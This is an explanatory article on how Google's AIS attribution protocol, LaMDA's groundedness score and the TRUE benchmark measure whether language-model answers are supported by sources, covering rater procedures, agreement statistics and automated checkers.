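# Google's attribution and groundedness metrics in outside factuality evaluation

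## Attribution, groundedness and what outside evaluators could reuse

In research on language models, attribution means that an identified source supports a statement, whether or not the statement is true. Language models can produce fluent but invented statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In 2021 and 2022, Google researchers published three ways to check for support. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defined Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a protocol in which human raters decide whether they can understand a text and whether a given source fully supports it. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) scored Google's dialogue model of that name for groundedness. Among responses that make claims about the external world, groundedness is the share whose claims are supported by authoritative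 external sources. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) gathered eleven existing human-labelled datasets and used them to test automatic checkers.

Evaluators outside Google then reused a definition, some labelled data, one released model or, in some cases, only the vocabulary. Most also replaced human raters with software, since human rating is slow and expensive. Checking whether the software's ratings match those people would have given takes some statistics, and is separate from judging whether the definition was good.

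### Support and truth

Under the AIS definition, a statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The statement need not be true. If a web page misdates an album to 2006, an answer that repeats 2006 passes.

A true answer can also fail an attribution check. Rashkin and colleagues had raters check human-written reference answers as well as model output. One reference answer said the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" came from the musical *Carousel* and added the year 1945. The year is right, but the passage attached to the answer, about Liverpool football club, mentions the musical without giving its date, and the raters marked the answer as not attributable.

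Attribution metrics rate support rather than truth partly because truth is so hard to rate. Honovich and colleagues argue that a verdict on truth depends on the rater's own knowledge, values and beliefs. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, who applied AIS to short factual answers in *Attributed Question Answering* (2022), think it is extremely hard to judge whether any but the simplest claims are factual. Support is also more practical to check, because a rater who has the passage need only read it. A rater who has only the answer must look for evidence or compare the answer with a stored reference, which may be out of date.

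The drawback is that the result depends heavily on the source. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, point out that claims supported by evidence can still be false. They cite a study from the same year in which experts judged 51% of attributions to rest on unreliable sources. Rashkin and colleagues accept this limitation. They treat checking against a known source as necessary but not sufficient, and leave source quality to another measure.

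In practice, LaMDA's groundedness raters come much closer to judging whether a response is true than AIS raters do. Thoppilan and colleagues write that grounding in known sources does not guarantee factual accuracy, which sounds like the AIS position. Yet they instruct raters to judge whether the response is "factually correct", to check each claim with a search tool, and to answer "No" where the response departs from the general consensus. The search is not limited to a fixed passage. Loose terminology makes this difference easy to miss. Honovich and colleagues, for example, use "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably to mean supported by a given text.

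### A worked example

A small constructed case, which adapts an example from the AIS paper, gives the different instruments something common to score. The source contains two pieces of information: George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943, and his debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. A system answers:

> George Harrison's first solo album was Wonderwall Music. It was released in November 1968, when he was 26.

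He was 25. He had turned 25 that February and would not turn 26 until the next one.

The answer gets the album and the date right but the age wrong, and the correct facts are not cleanly separated from the error by sentence. The source doesn't state the age, so a checker has to work out that "he" is Harrison and then subtract one date from another. Rashkin and colleagues, whose original example has the correct age, hold that a source can support a statement through this kind of arithmetic, though they list the case among those that raters may find difficult.

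### Putting software in the rater's place

Many systems that need such checks use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to a language model to write an answer. The passages are a convenient source to check the answer against, but the answer did not necessarily come from them. As Li and colleagues note, the model can blend the passages with what it learned in training.

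The checking often draws on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. NLI datasets commonly use three labels. With the Harrison source as premise, "*Wonderwall Music* came out in 1968" follows (entailment), "Harrison was 26 when it came out" conflicts with the premise (contradiction), and "the album sold well" is neither established nor ruled out (neutral). An entailment model, which is trained on labelled pairs to do this task, can stand in for the AIS rater by taking the source as premise and the answer as hypothesis. Contradiction and neutral then both count as "not supported", and Honovich and colleagues merged such labels in the same way.

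An automated judge is software that replaces the human rater. It can be an entailment model, a classifier trained specifically for the job, or a general language model that follows written instructions. Many judges output a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the cutoff. Bohnet and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or more as support.

### Two levels of agreement

Suppose a system gives 100 answers and human raters find 70 of them supported. An automated judge wrongly accepts 10 of the 30 unsupported answers and wrongly rejects 10 of the 70 supported ones. It therefore reports 70% support, the same as the human raters, despite being wrong on 20 answers. Its agreement with the raters is perfect at system level, where only averages are compared, but 80% at item level, where each verdict is compared.

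Whether a judge must be accurate on individual answers or only on system averages depends on the use. A developer comparing how well two systems cite can tolerate errors that cancel out. Canceling doesn't help someone who uses the judge to delete unsupported answers or warn readers about them, because each error affects a particular answer. Honovich and colleagues tested checkers on single examples for this reason. They had in mind uses such as filtering out inconsistent text, and they considered correlations between system averages uninformative about yes/no decisions.

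It is also something of an accident that the errors cancel. The judge above accepts a third of unsupported answers and rejects a seventh of supported ones. With the same error rates, it would report about 80% for a better system with 90 supported answers out of 100, and about 54% for a worse one with 40. It would still rank the three systems in the right order. The judge's averages and the human averages lie on a straight line, so Pearson's coefficient, the usual measure of correlation, is 1. The coefficient would be 1 for any rising straight line, including those on which the two averages differ.

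The best-known figure in the field is the correlation of 0.96 that Bohnet and colleagues found, across their question-answering systems, between human AIS ratings and AutoAIS, an automatic substitute that uses an entailment model. On individual questions, the correlation was much lower and varied more from system to system, and they advise against reading individual scores too closely. They recommend AutoAIS for tracking development, provided the system being tested doesn't also use it as a component.

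### Correcting for chance and for the cutoff

Raw agreement flatters a judge when nearly all answers fall on one side. If 90% of answers are supported, software that accepts everything agrees with the humans 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Chance-corrected measures deduct the agreement that would arise if judge and human gave out their labels independently, each at their usual rate. For Cohen's kappa, with observed agreement p_o and expected chance agreement p_e, the formula is

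κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows kappa for a judge that makes 20 errors, 10 in each direction, on each of three sets of 100 answers.

| Answers humans accept | Average the judge reports | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 70 | 70% | 80% | 0.52 |
| 90 | 90% | 80% | −0.11 |

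In the bottom row, only 10 answers are unsupported, and the judge accepts all 10. It fails completely at its purpose, which is to catch unsupported answers, yet it still has the correct average and 80% agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. It can also differ between results with the same raw agreement. When Rashkin and colleagues compared pairs of their own raters on the support question, the pairs agreed 89% of the time on both news summaries and one set of conversational answers, but alpha was 0.69 for the summaries and 0.76 for the conversational answers. Because human raters sometimes disagree, no automated judge should be expected to match a single human label every time.

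For judges that output scores, Honovich and colleagues report ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of supported examples that score above a cutoff against the share of unsupported examples that do, for every possible cutoff. The area under it is the chance that a random supported example scores higher than a random unsupported one. Suppose a checker gives two supported answers 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsupported answers 0.7 and 0.2. It orders three of the four supported-unsupported pairs correctly (only 0.6 against 0.7 is wrong), so its ROC AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

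ROC AUC lets evaluators compare checkers without first picking a cutoff, but a high value means only that a good cutoff may exist. A checker that scored every supported answer above 0.8 and every unsupported one between 0.6 and 0.7 would have a perfect ROC AUC of 1, yet with a cutoff of 0.5 it would accept every answer. The user still has to find a suitable cutoff, ideally on labelled examples that resemble the text to be judged.

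### What Google released

Rashkin and colleagues published the AIS guidelines, including the instructions to raters word for word. Google also released the majority verdicts on the model outputs in that study, along with the number of raters, out of five, who agreed, but outside evaluators have to get the source texts from the original datasets. For *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues converted eleven existing published datasets to a common yes/no label, and they made the code public.

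Bohnet and colleagues went further and released every system response in their study with its human and automatic ratings, which they suggested others could use to train better automatic judges. One of the team also put the entailment model behind AutoAIS, *t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The model has 11 billion parameters and, despite its name, is not the one that the *TRUE* paper scored. Google made the repository's first commit on 7 December 2022 and offers the checkpoint under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It was the easiest item on this list to adopt, since it needs no raters.

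Google did not release LaMDA. The AIS team worked with nine full-time annotators, trained them through pilots and feedback, and settled difficult cases as they arose. Another group can copy the written instructions, but it has to train its own annotators and develop a shared understanding of how to apply them.

The status of the groundedness ratings is less clear. Thoppilan and colleagues printed the questions they asked raters but did not announce a release of the answers. They told participants that the data "would not be released externally", but that promise appears in their account of collecting safety conversations and does not mention groundedness. The paper does not rule out a later release. From the paper alone, an outside evaluator could repeat the groundedness questions but could not test an automated judge against the raters' answers.

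### Four kinds of reuse

Outside work that invokes these instruments stands in quite different relations to them, and the relation determines how much of Google's evidence carries over.

ALCE, a 2023 Princeton University benchmark for answers with citations, uses Google's released entailment checkpoint to decide whether cited passages support a sentence. Bohnet and colleagues' comparison of the checkpoint with human ratings is directly relevant, but they tested short answers to search questions against Wikipedia paragraphs, and longer answers with several citations are harder to judge.

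AttrScore, from Ohio State University in 2023, adapts the AIS question of whether a reference supports a statement by splitting "no" into two labels, one for references that contradict the statement and one for those that merely fail to establish it. This distinction could be useful for cases like the Harrison answer, where the source rules out the age of 26 rather than just omitting it. AIS has no human ratings for the distinction, so the new label needs its own validation.

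Under AIS, a whole output fails if any part of it lacks support. FActScore, a 2023 metric for long texts, avoids a single verdict because long texts mix supported and unsupported information. It splits the text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. A FActScore of 80% can therefore mean that a fifth of the facts in one biography are unsupported, while an AIS score of 80% means that a fifth of the outputs in a set failed.

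TruLens, an open-source toolkit for testing retrieval-augmented systems, uses the word "groundedness" for a different measure from LaMDA's. TruLens scores how well the retrieved passages support an answer, while LaMDA's raters looked for authoritative sources wherever they could find them. If a system retrieves a page with the wrong release date and repeats that date, it can get full marks for groundedness from TruLens, but a LaMDA rater with a search engine would probably have caught the mistake.

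## The human ratings behind AIS and LaMDA's groundedness score

For both AIS and LaMDA's groundedness score, human raters read a system's responses one at a time and answer a short series of questions about each. Anyone automating these ratings needs to know the procedure in detail, because what the raters could see and which responses were excluded from the count can change a score as much as the metric's definition does.

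### Filling in what an answer means

The "According to P, s" test works only if s makes sense by itself, and much of a dialogue system's output doesn't. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when *Wonderwall Music* came out and the system replies "25 years old", the test becomes "According to P, 25 years old", which nobody can sensibly check.

Rashkin and colleagues deal with this using the linguistic notion of an explicature, a paraphrase that keeps a sentence's meaning in context but makes sense without the earlier conversation. For the reply above, it would be "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out", which is the sentence to test against the source.

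The explicature also has to be a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret if they know when it was spoken. "He was 25 years old" fails because "he" could be anyone. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because he was 25 for only a year and the sentence doesn't indicate which year. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies, because the 15 years are counted back from the time of speaking.

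In the full definition, a sentence s in a context c (the earlier conversation plus the time) is attributable to identified sources if four conditions hold:

1. The system provides, along with s, some parts P of a larger collection, such as paragraphs from Wikipedia.
2. The sentence s is interpretable in c, so that it has an explicature.
3. That explicature is a standalone proposition.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the statement "According to P," followed by the explicature.

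A system that provides no source therefore can't pass, however accurate it is. The third condition excludes questions. "Have you heard that album?" is clear, but it makes no claim that a source could support.

The fourth condition leaves the most room for interpretation. The definition sets no level of confidence, and it refers to a generic hearer, while real raters bring their own background knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues accept that this will influence some verdicts. In one of their examples, the source gives the running times of three films, and the statement gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The rater has to add the three numbers and know that these films make up the trilogy.

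### The rating, step by step

Raters don't see this notation. When they rate conversational answers, they first see the conversation and the system's response, with the source hidden. They then answer the interpretability question, "Is all of the information relayed by the system response interpretable to you?" A response fails if a pronoun has no clear referent or the grammar breaks down. The guidelines give the example of a user who asks how many championships Michael Jordan won and gets a reply beginning "it is the best team", where no reading of "it" makes sense.

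Hiding the source matters because a rater who can see it will use it to make sense of a vague response, often without noticing, and the system then gets credit for clarity that came from the source. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial to keeping raters strict. Even after the source appears, the guidelines tell raters to ignore it when working out what the response means.

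Raters see the source only if they find the response interpretable. They then judge whether the source fully supports all of the information in the response. The guidelines offer two tests to help them decide. One is the "according to the document" test. The other, from the ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network, is whether the person who wrote the source would consider the response an accurate representation of it. A response can fail by leaving out important context, even if every phrase in it has a counterpart in the source.

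A single unsupported detail fails the whole response. In the guidelines' example, the source says the New York subway opened in 1904. The answer "1904" passes, but "late 1904" fails because the source doesn't specify the part of the year. The subway did open in October, but the rater has to go by the source. For news summaries, Rashkin and colleagues give a further reason to judge the text as a whole: two passages can each match the article but misrepresent it when combined, for example by putting events in the wrong order. The drawback is that a response with one slip gets the same verdict as one that is invented throughout.

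Raters must also ignore whether the source is trustworthy and whether the response is relevant. When asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, one model listed the bands at its forefront, and the raters passed the response because the source supported the list. Teaching raters to set these concerns aside was hard because people tend to judge quality as a whole.

A rater can also flag an item instead of judging it. Raters flag missing or garbled text, sources too short to show what they are about, and sources that only an expert could follow, such as a table of biochemical reactions. Flagged items don't count toward the scores. On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, a dataset of conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia passages, flags removed 4% to 8.5% of responses, depending on the system.

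Five people rate each response, and the majority decides. The results are reported as the percentage of unflagged responses that are interpretable and the percentage of interpretable responses that are attributable. The second percentage can mislead on its own because it leaves out uninterpretable responses. Rashkin and colleagues tested a small version of Google's T5 language model on QReCC, a dataset of multi-turn question answering, before and after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Fine-tuning raised the attributable share of interpretable answers modestly, from 82.6% to 87.9%, but it raised the interpretable share from 43% to 99%. Multiplying the two percentages shows that the share of all answers that were both interpretable and attributable rose from about 36% to 87%.

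### Nine raters in Hyderabad

The nine AIS raters worked in Hyderabad, India, under a project manager. They were native speakers of Indian English with no background in linguistics. Their training began with pilots of 50 to 100 items, in which they had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers read the justifications to find errors in reasoning, gave the raters feedback, and rewrote the instructions to emphasize those points. Later they inspected a portion of the ratings, ruled on difficult cases that the raters had collected, and added the recurring ones to the guidelines. Some of these rules cover names, such as whether a source has to give both first name and surname to identify a person.

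In the pilot, raters took an average of about 375 seconds to rate a conversational answer and 687 to rate a news summary, including the time spent writing a justification. By the end, when they no longer wrote justifications, the averages had fallen to 73 and 264 seconds. Five raters judged each item, so each answer still took about six minutes of labour in total and each summary about 22.

A project lead from the annotation team also audited samples of the ratings and put their quality at 99% for conversational answers, 98% for summaries and 96% for descriptions of tables. These figures are limited evidence of accuracy, because the auditor was checking their own team's work and in most cases checked only a small sample (4% of the conversational ratings, compared with 26% of the table ratings). Rashkin and colleagues noticed that the reported quality was lower where the sample was larger,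 and they suggest that the 96% is the most representative figure. The audits do show raters improving with practice. Quality on summaries rose from 67% in the first batch to 87%, 94% and then 100%, although the 67% is based on only five or six ratings.

### How far the raters agreed

Agreement between raters is better evidence than the audits. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for both questions. This measure corrects for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For two of the datasets, Rashkin and colleagues also compared the raters with experts, two of the paper's co-authors. The experts separately rated 50 examples from each dataset in the same interface, then discussed their answers until they agreed. They could also mark either answer as acceptable.

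| Text rated | Interpretability, among raters | Support, among raters | Interpretability, against experts | Support, against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 0.46 | 0.69 | −0.04 | 0.61 |
| Conversational answers (QReCC) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Conversational replies (*Wizard of Wikipedia*) | 0.60 | 0.79 | not tested | not tested |
| Descriptions of tables (ToTTo) | 0.84 | 0.74 | not tested | not tested |

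On the support question, the raters agreed with one another fairly well, with an alpha of 0.69 to 0.79, and less well with the experts. Alpha may have been lower for summaries because raters accepted between 87% and 99% of each model's interpretable summaries, and labels that lopsided tend to lower alpha. Raw agreement was the same as on QReCC, so raters didn't necessarily find summaries harder to check.

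The −0.04 for whether a summary was interpretable is much worse, and means that the raters matched the experts no better than chance. The CNN/DM summaries are based on the highlights that journalists put at the top of an article, and they are often vague when read alone. One consists of a statement that a university lecturer "shares his expert advice" and another of a statement that anyone can improve their tasting skills in four hours. The raters thought these were clear, but the experts did not. Rashkin and colleagues are relaxed about the difference, because the interpretability question only filters what goes on to the support question. However, the AIS score for summaries therefore covers some texts that the experts would have excluded.

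The experts were also stricter about support. Most of the disagreements arose where the response or the source was vague, and for conversational answers they usually involved names. In one case, a user asked about a charity that the singer John Mayer works for, and the system answered that John Mayer created the Back to You fund in 2002. The supporting sentence in the source says only "mayer". The raters accepted the answer, but the experts rejected it because the surname alone left some doubt that this was the same person. Anyone who follows celebrity news would recognize him from the list of former girlfriends earlier in the passage, but the guidelines ask raters to apply the test without further assumptions. The case is still close, because the passage later mentions that the foundation auctions "exclusive john mayer items".

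The raters were not always lenient about names either. In a similar case, the source referred to the American politician Ann Veneman only as "she" and "veneman". Three of the five raters marked the answer as unsupported, so one changed vote would have reversed the label.

The alphas in the table describe individual ratings, whereas AIS scores use the majority of five, which should be more reliable. If each rater were right 85% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right about 97% of the time. But voting doesn't remove mistakes that most raters share. If most of them are lenient about surnames, the majority rating will be lenient as well, and software trained on their labels will probably be too.

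More recent studies report roughly similar levels of human agreement. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that annotators checking single facts against cited, time-stamped segments agreed 86.1% of the time, and compares this with 82.2% in a 2023 study. The AIS raters' pairwise agreement on support was 88% to 92%. In *VISTA* (2025), undergraduates with formal training in linguistics judged whether model-generated statements were factual, with an alpha of 0.832. That is higher than any AIS alpha for support, but the tasks differ too much to credit the linguistics training for the difference.

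### How LaMDA's raters scored groundedness

Thoppilan and colleagues also used *Wizard of Wikipedia*. They took 784 turns from its dialogues, gave the model the conversation up to each one, and had it generate the next response. Three crowdworkers rated each response, and the majority determined its rating.

Under the instructions, raters first judge whether the conversation is understandable, then decide whether the response contains any factual claims. Claims about the speaker, the user or anyone who isn't publicly known don't count, because nobody can verify them objectively. For example, a model with an adopted persona doesn't need a source for the claim that it baked three cakes last week. Raters should answer "Yes" if the response contains at least one factual claim or a web link, or if they are unsure.

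If there is a claim, the rater checks it with a search tool and answers "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure". The rater answers "No" if a link doesn't open, and "Not Sure" if the claim is controversial or can't be verified objectively. Thoppilan and colleagues don't say how to count "Not Sure" or what to do when three raters give three different answers, so anyone repeating the measurement has to invent those rules.

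They calculate three percentages from the ratings. Let N be the number of all responses, C the number that contain claims about the external world, and S the number of those whose claims authoritative external sources can support. Then

groundedness = S / C

informativeness = S / N

Citation accuracy is the share of responses with explicit claims about the external world that cite the web addresses of their sources. Its denominator is slightly different because it leaves out claims of well-known fact, such as "horses have four legs". Despite its name, the metric doesn't measure whether the cited page supports the claim.

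Suppose 80 of 100 responses contain claims about the world, and sources support 56 of those 80. Groundedness is 56/80, or 70%, and informativeness is 56/100, or 56%. If 10 of the 80 contain only well-known facts and 42 of the other 70 include a link to their source, citation accuracy is 42/70, or 60%. The 20 responses without such claims, such as "That's a great idea", don't affect groundedness but do lower informativeness. Groundedness needs to be read alongside informativeness because a model that made only one claim in 100 responses, and made it with a source's support, would have a groundedness of 100% and an informativeness of 1%.

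### What LaMDA scored in 2022

The published results, now mainly of historical interest, cover three stages of the largest model, which had 137 billion parameters. The first is the model after only pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. The second is the model after fine-tuning for conversational quality and safety. The third, the full LaMDA, was also trained to look up its claims with a set of tools, including a search system, and to revise its draft before replying. The last two columns below follow from the paper's figures but do not appear in it. Since groundedness and informativeness have the same numerator, dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of responses that made any claim.

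| Version | Groundedness | Informativeness | Responses with claims | Responses with claims not found supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71% | 30% |
| Tuned for quality and safety | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74% | 24% |
| Full LaMDA | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85% | 23% |

The full model's citation accuracy was 65%. Fine-tuning also helped smaller models. The full 8-billion-parameter version reached a groundedness of 64.6%, higher than the much larger model that was only pre-trained.

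The last step, learning to search, raised groundedness by about five points. But in the extra columns, the share of responses containing a claim that raters didn't find supported fell only from 24% to 23%, a difference too small to mean much with 784 responses. The score rose mainly because LaMDA made more claims that raters found supported. That is a real improvement, but users would have encountered an unsupported claim about as often as before.

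It's hard to tell how reliable the groundedness ratings are. Thoppilan and colleagues report no agreement figures for them, and acknowledge that they did not examine patterns of disagreement between crowdworkers and made only limited efforts to compare crowdworkers with experts. For the separate safety ratings, four experts judged 100 conversations to create a reference set for quality control, but the paper describes nothing similar for groundedness.

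### Where the two procedures differ

The two ratings differ most in the choice of source. AIS raters use the source they are given, while LaMDA raters can search for any reliable one. In the AIS study, the passages came with the datasets, so the systems didn't choose them. As a check on the method, Rashkin and colleagues included T5 models that never saw the passage. Attribution fell sharply, as it should, but the passage still supported 22% to 25% of those models' interpretable answers. A positive AIS rating therefore establishes that the source supports the answer, but the answer may not have come from that source.

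In both procedures, raters give one verdict for the whole response. LaMDA's raters check "each and every factual claim" and answer "No" if even one is wrong.

AIS counts small talk in its denominator, while LaMDA's groundedness score leaves it out. In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, someone asked whether the other speaker had ever been to Kentucky, and the human reply began "my parents are from kentucky!" AIS raters failed the reply because no encyclopedia passage supports that. Under LaMDA's instructions, it wouldn't count as a factual claim. Only 15.6% of the human-written replies in the AIS sample were attributable, even though Rashkin and colleagues had tried to avoid chit-chat by sampling only replies to questions. The original writers weren't trying to make their replies attributable, and the researchers caution that strict attribution can conflict with the aims of a chatty system. A friendly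 chatbot could therefore score low on AIS and high on groundedness without stating anything false.

The AIS rating process is also much better documented than LaMDA's, with trained raters, revised guidelines and published agreement figures. Thoppilan and colleagues themselves describe AIS as "a more precise approach".

The Harrison answer from the worked example gave the right album and release date but gave his age as 26 instead of 25. Under AIS, the raters would first find the answer interpretable, since "it" can only be *Wonderwall Music* and "he" can only be Harrison. For the error to count under AIS, at least three of the five raters would have to work out his real age with the source in view and fail the whole answer. Under LaMDA's procedure, the answer contains factual claims, so it counts in the denominator of groundedness. A search would reveal the wrong age, so the answer would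 not count in the numerator. It also has no link, so it would normally count against citation accuracy.

Both procedures fail the answer, then. If the source gave 1942 as Harrison's birth year by mistake, though, 26 would pass under AIS alone.

### What an automated copy would have to keep

Even studies that still use human raters have simplified AIS. For *LAQuer* (2025), the researchers rated 160 examples themselves. They gave each fact, rewritten to make sense out of context, a yes or no for support and averaged the results. Scored this way, the Harrison answer would get about two thirds instead of zero. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) treats AIS as a yes/no classification, applied separately to each sentence in the context. Both studies keep the support question, but neither describes a separate interpretability rating with the source hidden.

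Software can cut the same corners. An entailment model that receives a source and an answer together, as in AutoAIS, covers only the support question. A faithful automated copy of AIS would have to keep these features:

- It interprets the answer using the conversation, but not the source, and can return "uninterpretable" as a result.
- It goes only by the source provided, without filling gaps from what the model learned in training. It still allows ordinary inference, such as working out an age from two dates.
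- It fails the whole answer for one unsupported detail, and ignores relevance and the quality of the source.
- It sets aside broken items and sources that are too thin to judge, and reports the interpretable share alongside the attributable share.
- Its developers test it against the majority of several trained raters, and check separately the cases on which those raters split.

To reproduce LaMDA's groundedness score, evaluators would have to decide which responses make claims about the world, leaving out personal remarks, and then search for authoritative sources themselves. Toolkit scores based on retrieved passages omit this search. Evaluators would also need a stated rule for "Not Sure", and they should report informativeness so that a system can't raise its score by avoiding claims.

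## The TRUE benchmark as a test for factual consistency checkers

TRUE tests automatic factual consistency checkers, whereas AIS and LaMDA's groundedness score evaluate the systems that write the answers. Google Research compiled the benchmark with co-authors from Tel Aviv University and Meta. Each example has a text, a source and a factual consistency label, which is "yes" if all the factual information in the text agrees with the source. A checker receives only the text and the source and returns a score.

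### Eleven rating schemes, one label

Honovich and colleagues wrote a rule for each of the eleven datasets, all in English, to convert the original labels to yes or no. They collected no new ratings.

| Dataset | Text to check | Examples | Share consistent | What counts as consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | News summaries | 671 | 33.2% | A majority of three annotators accepts every sentence |
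| SummEval | News summaries | 1,600 | 81.6% | All three experts give 5 out of 5 for consistency |
| MNBM | News summaries | 2,500 | 10.2% | A majority of three annotators finds no hallucination |
| QAGS-C | Summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles | 235 | 48.1% | A majority of three annotators accepts every sentence |
| QAGS-X | Summaries of articles in XSum, another news dataset | 239 | 48.5% | Same rule as QAGS-C |
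| BEGIN | Dialogue responses | 836 | 33.7% | The label is "entailment" |
| Q2 | Dialogue responses | 1,088 | 57.7% | A single annotator accepts the response |
| DialFact | Factual claims in dialogue | 8,689 | 38.5% | The evidence supports the claim |
| FEVER | Claims to verify against Wikipedia | 18,209 | 35.1% | The evidence supports the claim |
| VitaminC | Claims about revised Wikipedia passages | 63,054 | 49.9% | The evidence supports the claim |
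| PAWS | Pairs of similar sentences | 8,000 | 44.2% | Raters judge the pair to be paraphrases |

Some of these rules are much stricter than others. A SummEval summary with expert scores of 5, 5 and 4 counts as inconsistent, just like one with three scores of 1. Two of the three experts found nothing wrong with the first summary, so it would have passed under a majority rule like MNBM's. The SummEval rule also doesn't use the scores that five crowdworkers gave each summary.

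The conversion loses both the type of error and its severity. FRANK's annotators sorted mistakes into categories, and FEVER, VitaminC and DialFact distinguish claims that the evidence refutes from those it doesn't settle. TRUE merges all of these into "inconsistent". It also labels BEGIN's generic and off-topic responses "inconsistent", which fits awkwardly with the benchmark's own definition, which doesn't count opinions and chit-chat as factual information.

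Of the datasets in TRUE, PAWS is the least suited to testing factual consistency because it labels whether sentences are paraphrases. Two sentences are paraphrases only if they mean the same thing, so a sentence that repeats only half of its source is consistent with it but isn't a paraphrase. Honovich and colleagues included PAWS because its non-paraphrases usually contradict the original. In one pair, Tommy Lee and Michael Beinhorn swap the roles of producer and drummer.

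Honovich and colleagues defend the simple label partly because it matches the practical decision to keep or discard a text. They also argue that text generators were still so unreliable in 2022 that finer distinctions could wait, but this argument is weaker now. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) instead creates errors at several levels of severity to test whether a checker gives worse errors worse scores, which can't be tested with TRUE's labels.

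None of TRUE's labels come from AIS raters, although Honovich and colleagues cite the AIS study in support of their yes/no scheme. SummEval's labels come from experts who scored summaries, PAWS's from people who compared sentences, and Q2's from three of the dataset's creators. TRUE also has no equivalent of the AIS interpretability question. A good score on TRUE means that a checker agrees with this mix of annotators, and its agreement with AIS raters would need a separate test.

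### Scoring examples instead of systems

Earlier studies of consistency checkers mostly reported system-level correlation, which does not show whether a checker's individual verdicts are correct. It would also have been hard to apply to the TRUE datasets. FEVER's claims, for instance, come from human annotators, so there are no competing systems whose average scores can be compared.

ROC AUC works for every dataset and, unlike accuracy, doesn't reward a checker for giving everything the more common label. Honovich and colleagues multiply the figure by 100, so guessing scores 50. They also report accuracy, for which they had to choose a cutoff on each dataset. They picked the one that maximized

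√(TPR × (1 − FPR))

where TPR is the share of the target class that the checker catches and FPR is the share of the other class that it flags by mistake. Both have to be reasonable for the product to be high, so a checker can't score well by giving everything the same verdict.

### Entailment checks and question-answering checks

Three of the twelve methods in the study did much better than the rest. One was an entailment model, which the researchers made by training the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of deliberately difficult inference problems. The model checks the whole text against the whole source at once, and its probability of entailment is the score.

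SummaC, which other researchers had designed for summaries, also uses entailment, but it compares each sentence of the summary with each sentence of the source. It keeps the best score for each summary sentence and averages these scores. This works poorly when the support for a claim is spread across several source sentences. If the source for the Harrison answer gave his birth date and the album's release date in separate sentences, neither alone would establish his age, so SummaC would have trouble confirming even the correct age of 25.

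Q2, a method that shares its name with one of the datasets, checks a text by asking questions about it. A model picks out pieces of the text, such as names and dates, and writes a question that each one answers. Another model answers the same questions using only the source. An entailment model then compares the two sets of answers, and the average match is the score. For the Harrison answer, the questions might be which album was his first, when it came out, and how old he was at the time. The first two answers would match and the third would not, so the score would be about two thirds.

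### Results in 2022

The table gives averages over nine datasets. Honovich and colleagues left out VitaminC because SummaC was trained on it, and FEVER because VitaminC includes examples adapted from FEVER.

| Method | ROC AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 81.5 | 74.7% |
| SummaC | 81.4 | 74.9% |
| Q2 | 80.7 | 75.7% |
| Average of those three scores | 86.0 | 79.2% |
| BARTScore, the next best method | 72.2 | 67.6% |
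| Word overlap | 63.8 | 60.4% |

The three leading methods were practically tied, with Q2 having the lowest ROC AUC of the three but the highest accuracy. Each classified about three quarters of examples correctly. That figure is slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cutoffs on the same data they used to measure accuracy.

The methods had different strengths, however. Q2 scored 86.1 on DialFact, compared with 77.7 for the entailment model, but only 70.9 on QAGS-X, where the entailment model scored 83.8. These differences explain why averaging the methods' scores helped so much. Honovich and colleagues counted 25,761 examples that the average got right and at least one of the three methods got wrong. In 85% of them, only one method had erred, and the other two outweighed it. Model size also helped, as the 11-billion-parameter entailment model scored 4.7 points higher than a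 smaller T5 model with the same training.

The datasets also test different skills. On BEGIN, counting shared words gave a ROC AUC of 86.4, better than any of the three leading methods, because consistent responses reuse far more of the source's wording than inconsistent ones. On PAWS, where consistent and inconsistent pairs both share nearly all their words, the same count scored 51.1, barely better than guessing. An average over all the datasets can hide such differences, so a developer should look first at results on the datasets most like the text to be checked.

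### Errors in the checkers and in the labels

Honovich and colleagues manually reviewed 180 difficult examples: 80 that all three leading methods got wrong, and 100 that only one or two got wrong. In 21 of the 180, the methods missed a subtle inconsistency. One text called "philately" a French word, when the source said it was the English version of a French one. Q2 and SummaC are prone to such misses because they average scores over parts of a text, so correct details can outweigh a single error. Taking the lowest score instead would catch more errors but also reject more good texts.

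Personal statements caused problems in 10 of the 62 dialogue responses that Honovich and colleagues examined. One speaker said, "I've never heard of stamps", before correctly defining philately. A checker may mark the whole response as inconsistent because of the personal remark. They suggest filtering out such remarks automatically, much as LaMDA's raters ignored them.

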